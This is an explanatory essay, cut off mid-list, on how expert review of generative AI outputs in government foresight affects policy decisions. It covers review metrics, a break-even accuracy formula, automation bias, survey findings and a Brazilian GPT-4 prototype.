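# Expert review of AI outputs in anticipatory governance, and how it changes the final decision

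## What anticipatory governance is and where experts review AI output

Anticipatory governance means building the capacity to explore possible futures and act on them in policy early enough to influence what happens. A government that practises it looks for early signs of change, works out several ways events could unfold, tests its plans against each and revises the plans as results come in. Ongoing examples include Policy Horizons Canada, a federal foresight office, and the Finnish government's Report on the Future. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), however, most governments use foresight only sporadically.

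Much of this work is reading, summarising and drafting, and foresight teams now use generative AI (models that produce text or figures from written requests) for a good part of it. The OECD and World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), which draws on a survey of practitioners, found that most use AI to support research and automate analysis, while a smaller group treats it as a creative or analytical partner. Organisations that use AI this way usually say that human experts check the results. The value of this check depends on when in the process the experts review the output, what they can verify at that point, and whether their changes reach the official who decides.

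### Two sources of the idea, and the difference from prediction

David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, developed his version of anticipatory governance for nanotechnology, after a 2003 US law required research centres in that field to address the social implications of their work. In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010), Guston looked for options governments have between letting a technology proceed and banning it, such as licences, liability rules, standards and codes of conduct. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) gives the standard definition, "a broad-based capacity extended through society" for managing new technologies while they can still be managed. This capacity rests on foresight, public engagement, and integration, which means close collaboration between social scientists and laboratory scientists. Guston holds that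 a society has to build all three together.

Leon Fuerth, who had been national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, described a "system of systems" in *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2009). It has four components: a foresight system, a network that ties foresight to the policy process, a feedback system that compares results with expectations, and an open-minded institutional culture. *Anticipatory Governance Practical Upgrades* (Fuerth and Faber, 2012) turned this into proposals for the US executive branch, including a foresight cell of five to ten people inside the White House.

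In Fuerth's version, a small staff serves a senior official, so it is easy to add a specialist who checks an AI draft before the official sees it. In Guston's version, citizens and laboratory scientists are also supposed to help work out which futures deserve attention, so the specialist would do only part of the review.

Guston, Fuerth and Faber all distinguish anticipation from prediction. Guston insists that "anticipate" does not mean "predict", and that the aim is to set out several plausible futures for people to deliberate on. Fuerth and Faber define foresight as "the disciplined analysis of alternative futures" and prediction as a point statement of what will happen. They also separate foresight from forecasting, which applies statistical models to a closed set of assumptions and works best on quantities such as employment or population. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for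 Resilient Public Policy* likewise presents its 25 possible disruptions for 2030 to 2050 as hypothetical developments, not predictions.

Reviewers ask whether a prediction will come true. For a scenario, which describes one plausible future in detail so that plans can be tested against it, they ask whether it could happen and whether thinking about it would improve the plan. In a thesis on sustainability policy in several parts of the world, Muiderman found that most practitioners mix probable, plausible and contested futures, but that the resulting policies are still technocratic and oriented towards prediction.

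### One foresight project, from question to decision

Most AI output enters anticipatory governance through strategic foresight, the structured exploration of several plausible futures to inform decisions made now. Guides divide the work differently, but a full project goes through roughly the same stages. Suppose a water ministry has to decide whether to commit to a desalination plant that would run until 2060.

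The team starts by **framing the question**. A model can use the ministry's existing plans to draft candidate questions, a map of affected parties and a list of assumptions behind current policy. The expert can check now that the parties exist and have the powers shown on the map. She must also decide whether "Do we need the plant?" or "How much water should farming get?" would serve the ministry better. This is a judgment call, a choice between options that are all defensible on the evidence, and no later event will show which was right. Framing also affects the later steps, since a farmers' union missing from the map will probably be missing from everything that follows.

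**Horizon scanning** is the systematic search for early signs of change that may matter later. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, the British civil service's introduction to the subject, describes these signs as weak signals, which start as background noise and may turn out to belong to a significant pattern. A model can read thousands of news items, patents and abstracts and return forty summaries, each with a novelty score. An expert can immediately check whether each source exists and whether the summary is faithful to it. These checks are needed because a Brazilian prototype built for horizon scanning cited an article that does not exist. Whether a signal matters will become clear over years, if at all. Signals that the model read and left out are even harder to review, because the expert never sees them unless someone samples the discarded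 material.

The team **chooses drivers** from the signals. Drivers are the forces that will do most to shape the outcome, which here are rainfall, population, the price of energy and perhaps the cost of membranes. The model clusters the signals and ranks the candidate drivers. Fuerth and Faber note that practitioners mostly set such priorities by probability and impact, and they call foresight a craft as well as a discipline. Experts can test the data behind a trend now, but they can test the ranking only later and loosely, because even in 2050 people could still disagree about whether energy prices or migration did more to empty the reservoirs.

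For **scenarios**, the British guide recommends taking two uncertainties as axes and describing the world in each quadrant. Its example crosses Britain as leader or follower in innovation with a world of open or closed nations. The water ministry might cross mild or severe loss of rainfall with cheap or expensive energy. A model can write all four narratives in minutes, and the expert can spot contradictions, physical impossibilities and excessive similarity as she reads them. Plausibility is harder to check, because at most one of the four worlds will resemble the real 2050, and that will not show that the other three were badly made.

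Guston's centre met this problem long before generative AI. It wrote short scenes of nanotechnological futures based on the scientific literature, and researchers in the field reviewed them "to eliminate technical failings" before classes and other groups discussed them. The reviewers could do that task, but the centre then found that plausibility, which everyone wanted in a scene, was an underdeveloped concept, and it held an international workshop on it in 2009. An expert who approves an AI scenario as "plausible" today is still applying a standard that nobody has fully written down. She may also be skipping the most useful part of the exercise, because she receives a finished text without the discussion and debate that would go into producing one. The Government Office for Science says these are often as important as the foresight product.

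Some projects add **probability estimates**. Fuerth and Faber would keep prediction out of policymaking whenever possible, though they find forecasting useful as an input to foresight. A model might estimate a 30% chance that the region's reservoirs will fall below a third of capacity in some summer before 2030. The expert raises or lowers the figure, and by 2030 the outcome is known. One outcome is weak evidence because an event with a 30% chance should happen fairly often, so it takes many forecasts to show whether the expert's adjustments helped. A similar estimate for 2055 can't be checked until after everyone involved has stopped working. Forecasts can also affect the outcome. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, warns that a published forecast may influence decision-makers, markets or public sentiment and so make the forecast event more likely. A forecast can also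 make the event less likely, as when a ministry rations water after a warning and prevents the shortage, which makes the forecast look wrong.

In **impact assessment**, the team works out who each scenario would affect and how. The model produces chains of cause and effect, a table of affected groups and cost estimates. The expert can check the arithmetic and the cited studies, but she judges the causal links partly on experience, such as those from water prices to farm closures to rural schools. Later evidence will help test the links in the future that occurs, but the effects predicted in the other scenarios will never be tested.

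The **policy options** come next, such as building the plant now, buying the land and waiting, raising prices, or repairing leaking pipes. A model can list a dozen, with the legal changes each would need and how each would fare in the four scenarios. Experts can check legality and present cost now, but they can see performance only later, and only for the option the ministry adopts. Ranking the options again requires judgment, since someone has to weigh a farmer's livelihood against a city's tap water.

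Then an official **decides**, usually from a short briefing note, which a model may also have drafted. An expert can compare the note with the underlying analysis to see whether it reduces four scenarios to one or calls a 30% chance "likely". This is one of the few checks at this late stage that an expert can finish in an afternoon. It cannot establish that the decision was right, because nobody will see what would have happened if the official had chosen differently.

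### Positions an expert can hold

The phrase "human oversight" covers very different practices. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications of large language models and found that the literature refers to oversight without specifying who reviews the output, what the reviewer sees, or whether the reviewer may overrule the system. The studies come more from medicine, finance, education and public services than from foresight, but these details matter in a ministry too.

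An expert may be the *author*, using the model as an assistant. She picks the question, asks the model for pieces of text or analysis, and writes the scenario herself. She knows the material well and can change anything. But her influence is harder to study, because her ideas mix with the model's suggestions from the start, and often no separate AI proposal is left to compare with the final scenario.

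More often, the plan places the expert at a *review gate*, a fixed point where the process stops until a person accepts, changes or rejects the output. This is what "human in the loop" usually means. The Brazilian prototype has such gates between its steps. A gate guarantees only that the reviewer does something, which can be as little as clicking a button. She sees a finished text in the model's framing, often before she has formed her own view. This leaves her open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it.

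A *supervisor of a stream* is "over the loop", meaning that the system keeps producing outputs and she steps in on only some of them. Teams that do horizon scanning tend towards this arrangement because no one can read everything the model processes. The supervisor's influence depends heavily on which outputs reach her. If the software sends her only outputs marked as low-confidence, she won't see the mistakes marked as high-confidence.

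The *final decision-maker* is usually not the expert who reviewed the analysis. A minister or agency head reads two pages marked "reviewed by experts" and has no practical way to tell whether the experts spent a week on the sources or ten minutes on the wording. The expert is responsible for the analysis, but the official has authority over the policy and may reject a sound recommendation because the budget is gone or an election is near. So a review can improve the analysis without changing the decision. Fuerth saw this happen with work done entirely by people. The US National Intelligence Council had been publishing long-range studies that drew on as many as hundreds of scholars over several years, and he judged that they had little effect on how executive branch officials thought. That is one insider's impression, though Fuerth and Faber made the same gap their central problem and attributed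 it to politics, culture and the lack of any mechanism for bringing foresight and policymaking together.

### Measuring whether the review changed anything

Chaturvedi and colleagues also found that the governance literature measures neither oversight nor redress. Several measures are available, and they answer different questions.

The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's proposal, is the easiest measure to collect. The override rate is the share in which the reviewer changed or rejected the proposal. When reviewers can only accept or override, the two rates add up to 100%. Both can be calculated from a system's log, but neither shows whether anyone examined the proposal.

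Suppose a model gets five of the 100 factual entries in a horizon scan wrong. Reviewer A opens every source, finds the five errors and corrects them. Reviewer B opens no sources, changes five correct entries because they clash with his memory, and approves the rest unread.

| | Agreement rate | Wrong entries corrected (catch rate) | Right entries spoiled (mistaken-override rate) | Wrong entries at the end |
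| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 100% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 5 |
| Reviewer A | 95% | 5 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 0 |
| Reviewer B | 95% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 95 | 10 |

Both reviewers have the same 95% agreement rate in the log, although A reviewed the entries carefully and B was rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without an examination that could have changed the result. B's few interventions doubled the number of errors. The agreement rate also depends on the quality of the model. If the model had made 30 errors, A's rate would have been 70% for equally careful work. Only the catch rate and the mistaken-override rate distinguish the two reviewers, and calculating either requires knowing which entries were wrong.

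When there is no answer key, a team can record how much an expert changes her stated view after seeing the model's answer. She writes down her own answer, sees the model's, and then gives a final one. If she starts at 20%, sees the model's 60%, and settles on 30%, she has moved a quarter of the way toward the model's answer. An override rate doesn't measure this influence. The team can't measure it either if she sees the model's answer first, because nobody can then tell what she would have thought alone.

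*Change in the final recommendation* measures whether the review changed the recommendation the official received. Reviewers can correct forty footnotes without changing a recommendation to build a plant, but correcting a single figure for water demand can reverse it. To measure this, the ministry has to keep the unreviewed draft and work out what recommendation it would have led to.

*Change in quality* is the hardest to establish, because a different recommendation is not necessarily a better one. For factual entries, evaluators can count errors before and after review. They can score forecasts only once the forecast dates have passed. For a framing or a set of scenarios, they usually substitute ratings from independent raters who do not know which version an expert has reviewed. These ratings can show which version informed people prefer, but the raters may share the blind spots of the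 expert whose work they are rating.

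## What a reviewer can add, in theory

For items that have a right answer, the catch rate and the mistaken-override rate are enough to calculate whether a review makes the work more accurate. The calculation shows that a reviewer who improves a mediocre model's output can make a good model's output less accurate, even with the same two rates.

### The break-even formula

Take a batch of yes-or-no items, such as whether each study in the water ministry's scan really supports the summary. Let *a* be the share of items the AI gets right, *h* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her mistaken-override rate. An item can end up right in two ways. Either the AI was right and the reviewer left the answer alone, which accounts for a(1 − f) of all items, or the AI was wrong and she corrected it, which accounts for (1 − a)h. So

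accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Without review, accuracy would be a. The review therefore helps only if the errors she fixes, (1 − a)h, outnumber the right answers she spoils, af. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

h/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and the reviewer's catch rate has to be more than four times her mistaken-override rate. If the AI is right 95% of the time, her catch rate has to be more than nineteen times her mistaken-override rate.

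Suppose she catches half of the errors and spoils a tenth of the right answers.

| AI accuracy | Errors fixed per 100 items | Right answers spoiled per 100 items | Accuracy after review | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20 | 6 | 74% | +14 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 82% | +2 |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 86% | −4 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 9.5 | 88% | −7 |

These rates are plausible. Results in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) imply a catch rate of about 49% and a mistaken-override rate of about 8% for PhD-level specialists who audited an AI fact-checker.

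### The same reviewer with a better model

This reviewer leaves accuracy unchanged when the AI is right five times in six (about 83%). If the AI is right more often than that, she lowers accuracy, because she has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. However good the AI becomes, the reviewed work can't be more than 90% accurate, because she changes a tenth of the right answers to wrong ones.

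A reviewer doesn't have to be better than the model to be useful. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, supervised by doctors who are right in 80%. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) give a formula for such pairs in *Beyond AI advice*, assuming that a person who agrees with the AI keeps her answer. If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the tool's, she will disagree with it in 80% of the cases where it is wrong and in 20% of the cases where it is right. If she always insists on her own answer, the final accuracy is her own 80%. To beat the tool's 90%, she has to insist in more than 2.25 times as large a share of the disagreements where the tool is wrong as of those where it is right. Berger and colleagues conclude from ten datasets that people usually can't tell good advice from bad well enough.

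A sensible reviewer might also respond to a better model by overriding it less. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) analyzes this with signal detection theory, which separates how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct statements from how much evidence she requires before acting. The best evidence threshold rises with the odds that a statement is true. Under the theory's standard assumption of two bell curves of equal width, the reviewer in the table could avoid the loss at 95% by acting only on very strong evidence, but she could reach 95.1% at best. She would then spoil almost no correct statements but let through about 95 of every 100 errors.

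Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, found that a stricter threshold improved results when AI methods, with no people involved, reviewed AI answers to competition mathematics questions. Eight computer programs could overrule the original answer if enough of them agreed on another. When the requirement rose from five programs to six, the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones fell from 0.67 per 100 to zero, while the number of errors corrected fell only from 2.81 to 2.59 per 100. At even stricter settings, the programs corrected fewer errors.

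The catch rate may also fall as the model improves. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss rare errors disproportionately often. If so, the table overstates what a reviewer adds when the AI is highly accurate.

### Costs, partial corrections and responsibility

The formula counts every error equally. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled right answer, the reviewer in the table is worth having even when 95% of the AI's answers are right. Per 100 items, the unreviewed work contains five errors, which do 50 units of harm. After review, 2.5 missed errors do 25 units and 9.5 spoiled answers do 9.5, for a total of 34.5. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a paper on European law, Laux and Ruschemeier warn that efforts to prevent automation bias can lead people to discount AI output too much. But they add that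 oversight is meant to reduce risk, which may fit better with correcting too much than too little. This seems reasonable in the early stages of a horizon scan, where keeping a dull signal takes a few minutes of discussion and losing an important one may mean losing years of preparation.

The formula also doesn't account for partial corrections. An expert might lower a model's forecast of a region's water needs from 200 million cubic metres to 150 million when the region will need 120 million. The new figure is still wrong, but the ministry will plan a much smaller plant. If an item has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another. The log then records an override, but accuracy is unchanged.

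Responsibility is also separate from accuracy. A court or a parliament can hold an expert to account for an assessment she signed, but it can't do this with a model. A ministry might accept slightly less accurate work in exchange for that accountability, although it should then know how much accuracy it is giving up.

Checking also takes time, which the analysis so far leaves out. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who never makes a right answer wrong, so checking can waste time but can't reduce accuracy. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if nobody catches it. Checking is then worthwhile only if the model makes an error in more than about 0.85% of its drafts. Someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than this. The calculation depends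 on knowing how much time an uncaught error would waste. A foresight team could perhaps estimate that for a false figure in a briefing, but hardly for a missed signal about 2050.

### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer can correct an error only if she has information that reveals it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for assessing whether the relevant cues are accessible and arrive in time, and whether the person can notice them and has the power to intervene.

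Often the cues are missing because the expert relies on the same sources as the model. Suppose a government report overstates the groundwater in a valley and the model copies the figure. An expert who checks the figure against the same report will pass it. If 40% of a model's errors come from sources the expert also trusts, and she catches none of these but 80% of the others, she catches 48% of all the errors. Huang and colleagues criticise automated fact-checking for the same weakness, because a claim can match its citation even when the cited source is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

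*Reading the model's answer first* weakens her independence further, through an effect known as anchoring. In an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, people who first consider whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 may then estimate its price as much as $35,000 higher than people who first considered $30,000. People affected by an anchor confidently deny that it influenced them. An expert who reads "60%" before she has thought about a drought is exposed to the same effect.

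Experiments with AI show a similar pattern, though not uniformly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's low-confidence answers adopted most of the wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that the way a system presents its output can change how much evidence users require, and that domain expertise doesn't prevent this. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), however, reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes when they checked court cases against a set of requirements.

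A reviewer's beliefs about the model also affect how carefully she checks its work. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked company figures in short briefs. When he told it that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. We can't infer from one AI system how often people would do this, but an expert who has heard that a model is "nearly always right" has the same reason to stop checking.

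*Omissions* are probably the hardest errors to catch. The expert can question a false sentence because she can see it, but she has to notice a missing farmers' union or technology from her own knowledge, which is closer to doing the work again than to checking it. Ma and Zhang measured a version of this limit. When the most common of a model's 16 answers to a mathematics question was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect judge choosing from the list would have failed on the rest. An expert who picks the best four of ten AI-written scenarios has the same problem, and nobody can tell her whether the list was complete.

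### Supervisors who no longer do the work

To supply a missing item, an expert needs knowledge she acquired by doing the work herself. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plants and flight decks, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation removes the practice this knowledge depends on. Her argument starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

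Both duties require skills that the operator no longer uses. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, and people retrieve knowledge from memory efficiently only if they use it often. They also learn it through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. When an operator has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the job then requires more skill than ordinary operation did.

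If an organisation installed a computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator monitoring it has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. Sterz and colleagues raise the same problem about current AI in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), noting that much of the reason for building these systems is to outperform human experts.

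Part of the argument carries over to foresight. A scenario reviewer has days where a plant operator may have seconds, and she can look things up. But the slow loss of knowledge doesn't depend on time pressure. Someone who has read raw news items and patents for fifteen years knows roughly what a thin scan looks like. Her successor, who has only ever read AI summaries, may not, and the loss won't appear in any log because she will approve items at much the same rate. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice. A foresight unit could similarly have analysts scan some sources and write some scenarios without AI. This takes time, and it is hardest to justify when the model is doing well. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because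 their operators intervene so rarely.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Even a well-practised expert may have nothing reliable to contribute to some questions. Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein spent much of his studying the successes of firefighters and other professionals. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, expected to disagree about when to trust such people and found that they mostly did not. They set two conditions:

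- The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next.
- The expert has to have had the opportunity to learn these cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how, and they soon learned from the test whether they were right.

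Long-range foresight does badly on both conditions. An analyst who judges a ten-year outlook at 30 learns the result at 40, when many other things have changed and she may be in another job. She will probably never learn the result of a scenario set in 2060. Even with feedback, there may be no regularities to learn. Kahneman and Klein describe long-term political forecasting as, to a good approximation, a "zero-validity" environment. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasts, in which highly educated specialists did no better at long-term political prediction than untrained newspaper readers. More experience would not help if the events are too complex to forecast.

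The same expert can still be skilled at other parts of the project. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. A hydrologist has seen many dry winters lead to low summer reservoirs, so her objection to a forecast for next August deserves weight. She may object to the driver ranking for 2060 with equal conviction, but conviction is a poor guide to accuracy, and neither she nor the minister can easily see where her skill ends. Klein adds that recognising when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern is a mark of real expertise. The hydrologist might notice that a scenario has the local aquifer refilling at a speed she has never seen, which would be a good reason to send the draft back.

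The evidence against experts' long-range intuition is not a reason to trust the model instead, because it mostly reflects the difficulty of the task, and a language model faces the same task. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between clinical judgment and mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the mechanical method's advantage to consistency, since an algorithm applies weak cues in the same way every time. But they also say that a good algorithm needs, among other things, a measurable outcome, a body of similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change, none of which a 2060 scenario has.

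Defenders of expert review can reply that an expert's main contribution is something other than prediction, such as local knowledge or values. She may have *local knowledge* that no document contains, for instance that the valley's farmers stopped reporting their wells years ago. This is the best answer to the problem of shared sources, because it raises the catch rate for errors that published material can't expose. She may also bring *values* to a judgment call, such as how much hardship for farmers is acceptable in exchange for cheaper water in the city. There is no catch rate for such judgments, and her training as a hydrologist gives her no special authority to make them. In Guston's version of anticipatory governance, citizens would take part in these choices.

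A reviewer can also add *legitimacy*. Bainbridge observed that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component, and the In-Mind article reports that people are more comfortable with AI decisions when a person is involved. They may assume that this person can explain the result, hear an objection and change the outcome. A reviewer who can do these things is valuable even if accuracy stays the same. But if she has no authority to change the outcome, her review only makes people trust the output more than they should.

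### The hours a review takes

All of this assumes the expert has time to read the summaries. The 40 in the water ministry's scan are a modest load, but a broader scan might return 400. At three minutes each, those would take 20 hours of uninterrupted reading. Few senior experts can give a ministry half a working week for one stage of one project.

In three minutes, the expert can read a summary, open the link and see whether the article exists. Tracing a claim to its evidence takes far longer. Huang and colleagues used over 400 expert-hours to verify 944 claims from AI-written research reports, or about 25 minutes per claim, with up to four rounds of checking. They picked important and risky claims, so routine ones would take less time on average, but some single claims took hours. At 25 minutes per claim, tracing one claim from each of the 400 items would take about 167 hours, or more than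 four working weeks. In the 20 hours available, the expert could trace 48 claims.

The time limit restricts how many errors a reviewer can catch. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an existing error. If a dead link takes three minutes to find on average, a three-minute check has a 63% chance of catching it. If a misread study takes 25 minutes, the chance is 11%. A quick review can therefore catch most trivial errors while missing most serious ones. Fatigue lowers these chances further. Huang and colleagues noticed that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and then got worse.

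Naito's limit is that the number of outputs multiplied by the minutes each one needs must not exceed the minutes reviewers have. Naito wrote it for patent offices, courts and journals, which can't control how much people submit. A ministry has more control over its own scan and can ask the model for fewer items, but it will then depend more on the model's selection.

Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval*, tested a tool that makes this selection for health technology scans. It moves items that resemble those an analyst has already marked as relevant to the top of the list. In theory, analysts could skip about 65% of the manual screening and still find 95% of the relevant items, which would cut the ministry's 20 hours to seven. But during a real scan, an analyst doesn't know when she has reached 95%. With an automatic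 stopping rule, the saving fell to about 20%, or four of the 20 hours. Even at the 95% target, one relevant item in twenty would go unread, and in foresight this could be the unusual one that the scan was meant to find.

### What "better" means for each output

A reviewer also needs to know what she is trying to improve. Naito notes that text from a general-purpose model mixes different types of statement, which the reader has to sort before judging them. A single AI sentence might report that rainfall has fallen since 1990, infer that farms will close and recommend a higher water price. Naito would check facts for truth, inferences for plausibility, narratives for coherence and calculations for correctness, and would ask whether opinions have good reasons behind them. These tests apply to the outputs of a foresight project roughly as follows.

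| AI output | What makes it better | A change that makes it worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citation or factual entry | It is true and the source supports it | Replacing a correct but unfamiliar figure with a remembered one |
| Weak signal | The source is real and the possible change is worth following | Deleting it because nobody can yet show that it matters |
| Probability | It is calibrated | Moving every estimate towards 50% to be safe |
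| Scenario set | It is broad, coherent and useful for testing a plan | Making all the scenarios resemble the expected future |
| Impact assessment | The arithmetic is correct and the causal links are justified | Keeping only the effects that are easy to count |
| Policy options | They are lawful, feasible and really different | Removing an option because the minister will dislike it |

The break-even formula works well for citations and other facts, but it fits weak signals poorly. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) explains that such signals are inherently ambiguous and that people have to interpret what they mean. An expert can confirm that a report of an unusual illness is genuine, but it would be premature to call the signal itself true or false.

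Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. The ministry therefore has to judge the expert's changes over many forecasts, using scoring rules that also reward distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

A set of scenarios can get worse even if each scenario in it gets better. Suppose the model writes four futures for the water ministry, and in one of them a neighbouring country diverts the river. The expert finds this far-fetched and replaces it with a milder dispute over fees. The new scenario is more plausible, and a rater who saw only the two texts might well prefer it. But the ministry has lost the only scenario in which the river runs dry, so it can no longer use the set to test whether its plan would survive that.

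## Surveys and pilot projects in government foresight

Most evidence from inside foresight comes from practitioners describing their own work and project teams describing their pilots. These accounts give useful information about where experts check AI output and how much time teams save, but much weaker evidence about whether the checking improves the result, because they do not count errors before and after review.

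### What practitioners report

In mid-2025, the OECD and World Economic Forum asked 167 foresight experts in 55 countries how they use AI. They recruited respondents through the OECD's Government Foresight Community, the Forum's Global Foresight Network and the Dubai Future Foundation's network. Members of these networks are probably keener on new methods than officials who write an outlook once every few years, so the results describe the more active part of the profession.

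Two-thirds of respondents, or about 110 people, already used AI in their work. Of these users, 69% applied it to trend analysis or clustering, 63% to scenarios and 60% to horizon scanning. Some also used it to look for blind spots in human-written analysis. About half of respondents worked with off-the-shelf tools. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't normally stop for approval between the stages of a project or list what the expert changed, so a team that uses one has to arrange both itself.

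The OECD and Forum sort current practice into three levels:

- *Analysis augmentation*, where most respondents are, means that AI gathers and summarises material for a process that people still run.
- A *creative sparring partner* suggests scenarios, proposes a structure for the study and stress-tests ideas that people came up with.
- *Full integration*, which is very rare, means that customised tools or AI agents work on every stage, from scoping the question to communicating the results.

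An expert who uses AI to augment analysis usually still writes the analysis. With full integration, the expert is more likely to review or supervise the AI's work, but few respondents have worked that way yet.

Users describing AI's benefits cited time savings far more often (39%) than better quality and scope (7%). The white paper puts the gain from analysis augmentation at about 10–15%, or four to six hours in a 40-hour week. Tracing a claim takes 25 minutes by Huang and colleagues' figure, so those hours would be enough to trace between nine and fourteen claims. The estimate doesn't separate drafting from checking, so it is unclear whether respondents had already subtracted the time they spend checking.

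Checking AI outputs is also one of practitioners' main complaints. The most common concern was the quality and trustworthiness of the output (30%), followed by transparency and verification (12%). Practitioners said they often couldn't see the sources or reasoning behind an answer, so they had to work hard to validate it, which turned the work into "an audit rather than an exercise". This is a serious loss if the discussion is as valuable as the finished product. For example, if a water ministry's hydrologist and farming specialist spend an afternoon checking links, they lose that time for debating how a drier valley would affect the towns.

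Only 27% of the AI users, or about 30 people, said that their organisation had formal ethical guidelines in place. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and recruiting through networks adds an error of unknown size. The figure is also an imperfect measure of how many organisations have a review procedure, because guidelines can require staff to disclose their use of AI without stating who checks the output or who may reject it.

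Only 53% of public-sector respondents agreed that they had the relevant skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 93% in the private sector, though this measures confidence as much as skill. Many public-sector respondents also reported working under security rules that keep sensitive internal documents out of AI tools. Under those rules, a model drafts from public material, so an expert who has read the confidential files has more to add.

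The white paper recommends fact-checking and suggests running different AI tools in parallel to validate results. Comparing tools will expose an error only if they don't rely on the same faulty source.

The OECD and Forum also conclude that using AI makes people find it more useful. Among respondents who had used it for foresight, 43% called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16% of those who had not. But people who expect a tool to help are more likely to try it, and those who find it useless tend to stop, so the difference could arise even if using AI changed nobody's mind.

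The survey's most basic limit is that respondents can't report the errors they missed. An expert may remember the three figures she corrected last month but not know about the two wrong ones she approved, so she can't work out her own catch rate. She also may not know how far a draft influenced her, just as people affected by an anchor deny it. The survey therefore shows that practitioners consider expert checking necessary and laborious, but not how well it works.

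### A Brazilian prototype with gates between its steps

In *Assessment Method for Generative AI Technology in Foresight and Policy Design*, researchers in Brazil examined the outputs of an assistant they had built on GPT-4 to work out how AI technologies might affect public policy. The user names a country and a policy domain, and the assistant goes through 15 steps in about ten minutes. At review points between the steps, a person can check the output, ask for more detail or add information.

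The team ran the assistant on Brazilian electoral, environmental and labour policy and fact-checked what it produced. The main stages went as follows.

| Stage | What the model produced | What the team found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected parties | Public bodies, companies, universities, civil society groups and funders | Valid for Brazil, but too general at first |
| Research | Kinds of AI technology relevant to the domain | For labour, it listed articles instead of technologies, including one whose exact title does not exist |
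| Startups | Well-funded companies working in the domain | It analysed startups in a US context, not a Brazilian one |
| Laws | Federal laws that AI may affect | The main laws were there, with correct reference numbers |
| Scenarios | A baseline, an alternative and a disruptive future | Coherent, but without a timeline |
| Roadmap | Technologies, milestones and expected impacts | The time structure changed between cases |
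| Legal changes | Suggested updates to the laws | Coherent "in a first analysis" |
| Readiness score | 53% for electoral, 65% for environmental and 59% for labour policy | The model used different criteria for each score |

These errors call for different kinds of review. Anyone can catch the invented article by searching for its title, even without knowing labour law. The startup error is harder to notice because the companies may be real and the descriptions accurate. A reviewer has to remember that the question was about Brazil and notice the error before later steps build on it. Otherwise, a list of American companies could lead the model to suggest rules for a market that Brazil doesn't have.

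The readiness scores would probably mislead an official most easily. The model gave environmental policy 65% and electoral policy 53%, but the team had left the criteria open and the model chose new ones each time, so the 12-point gap doesn't show which area is better prepared. A minister who sees the two scores will naturally conclude that electoral law needs attention first. A reviewer has to compare the three calculations to find the problem, because checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal it. An official who runs the tool only for her own ministry has no other calculations to compare with hers.

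Four experts with PhDs, who between them covered foresight, roadmapping, AI and public policy, then evaluated the prototype. They used five criteria:

- signs that the model's answers were degenerating, a problem known as model collapse
- invented or incorrect information
- bias
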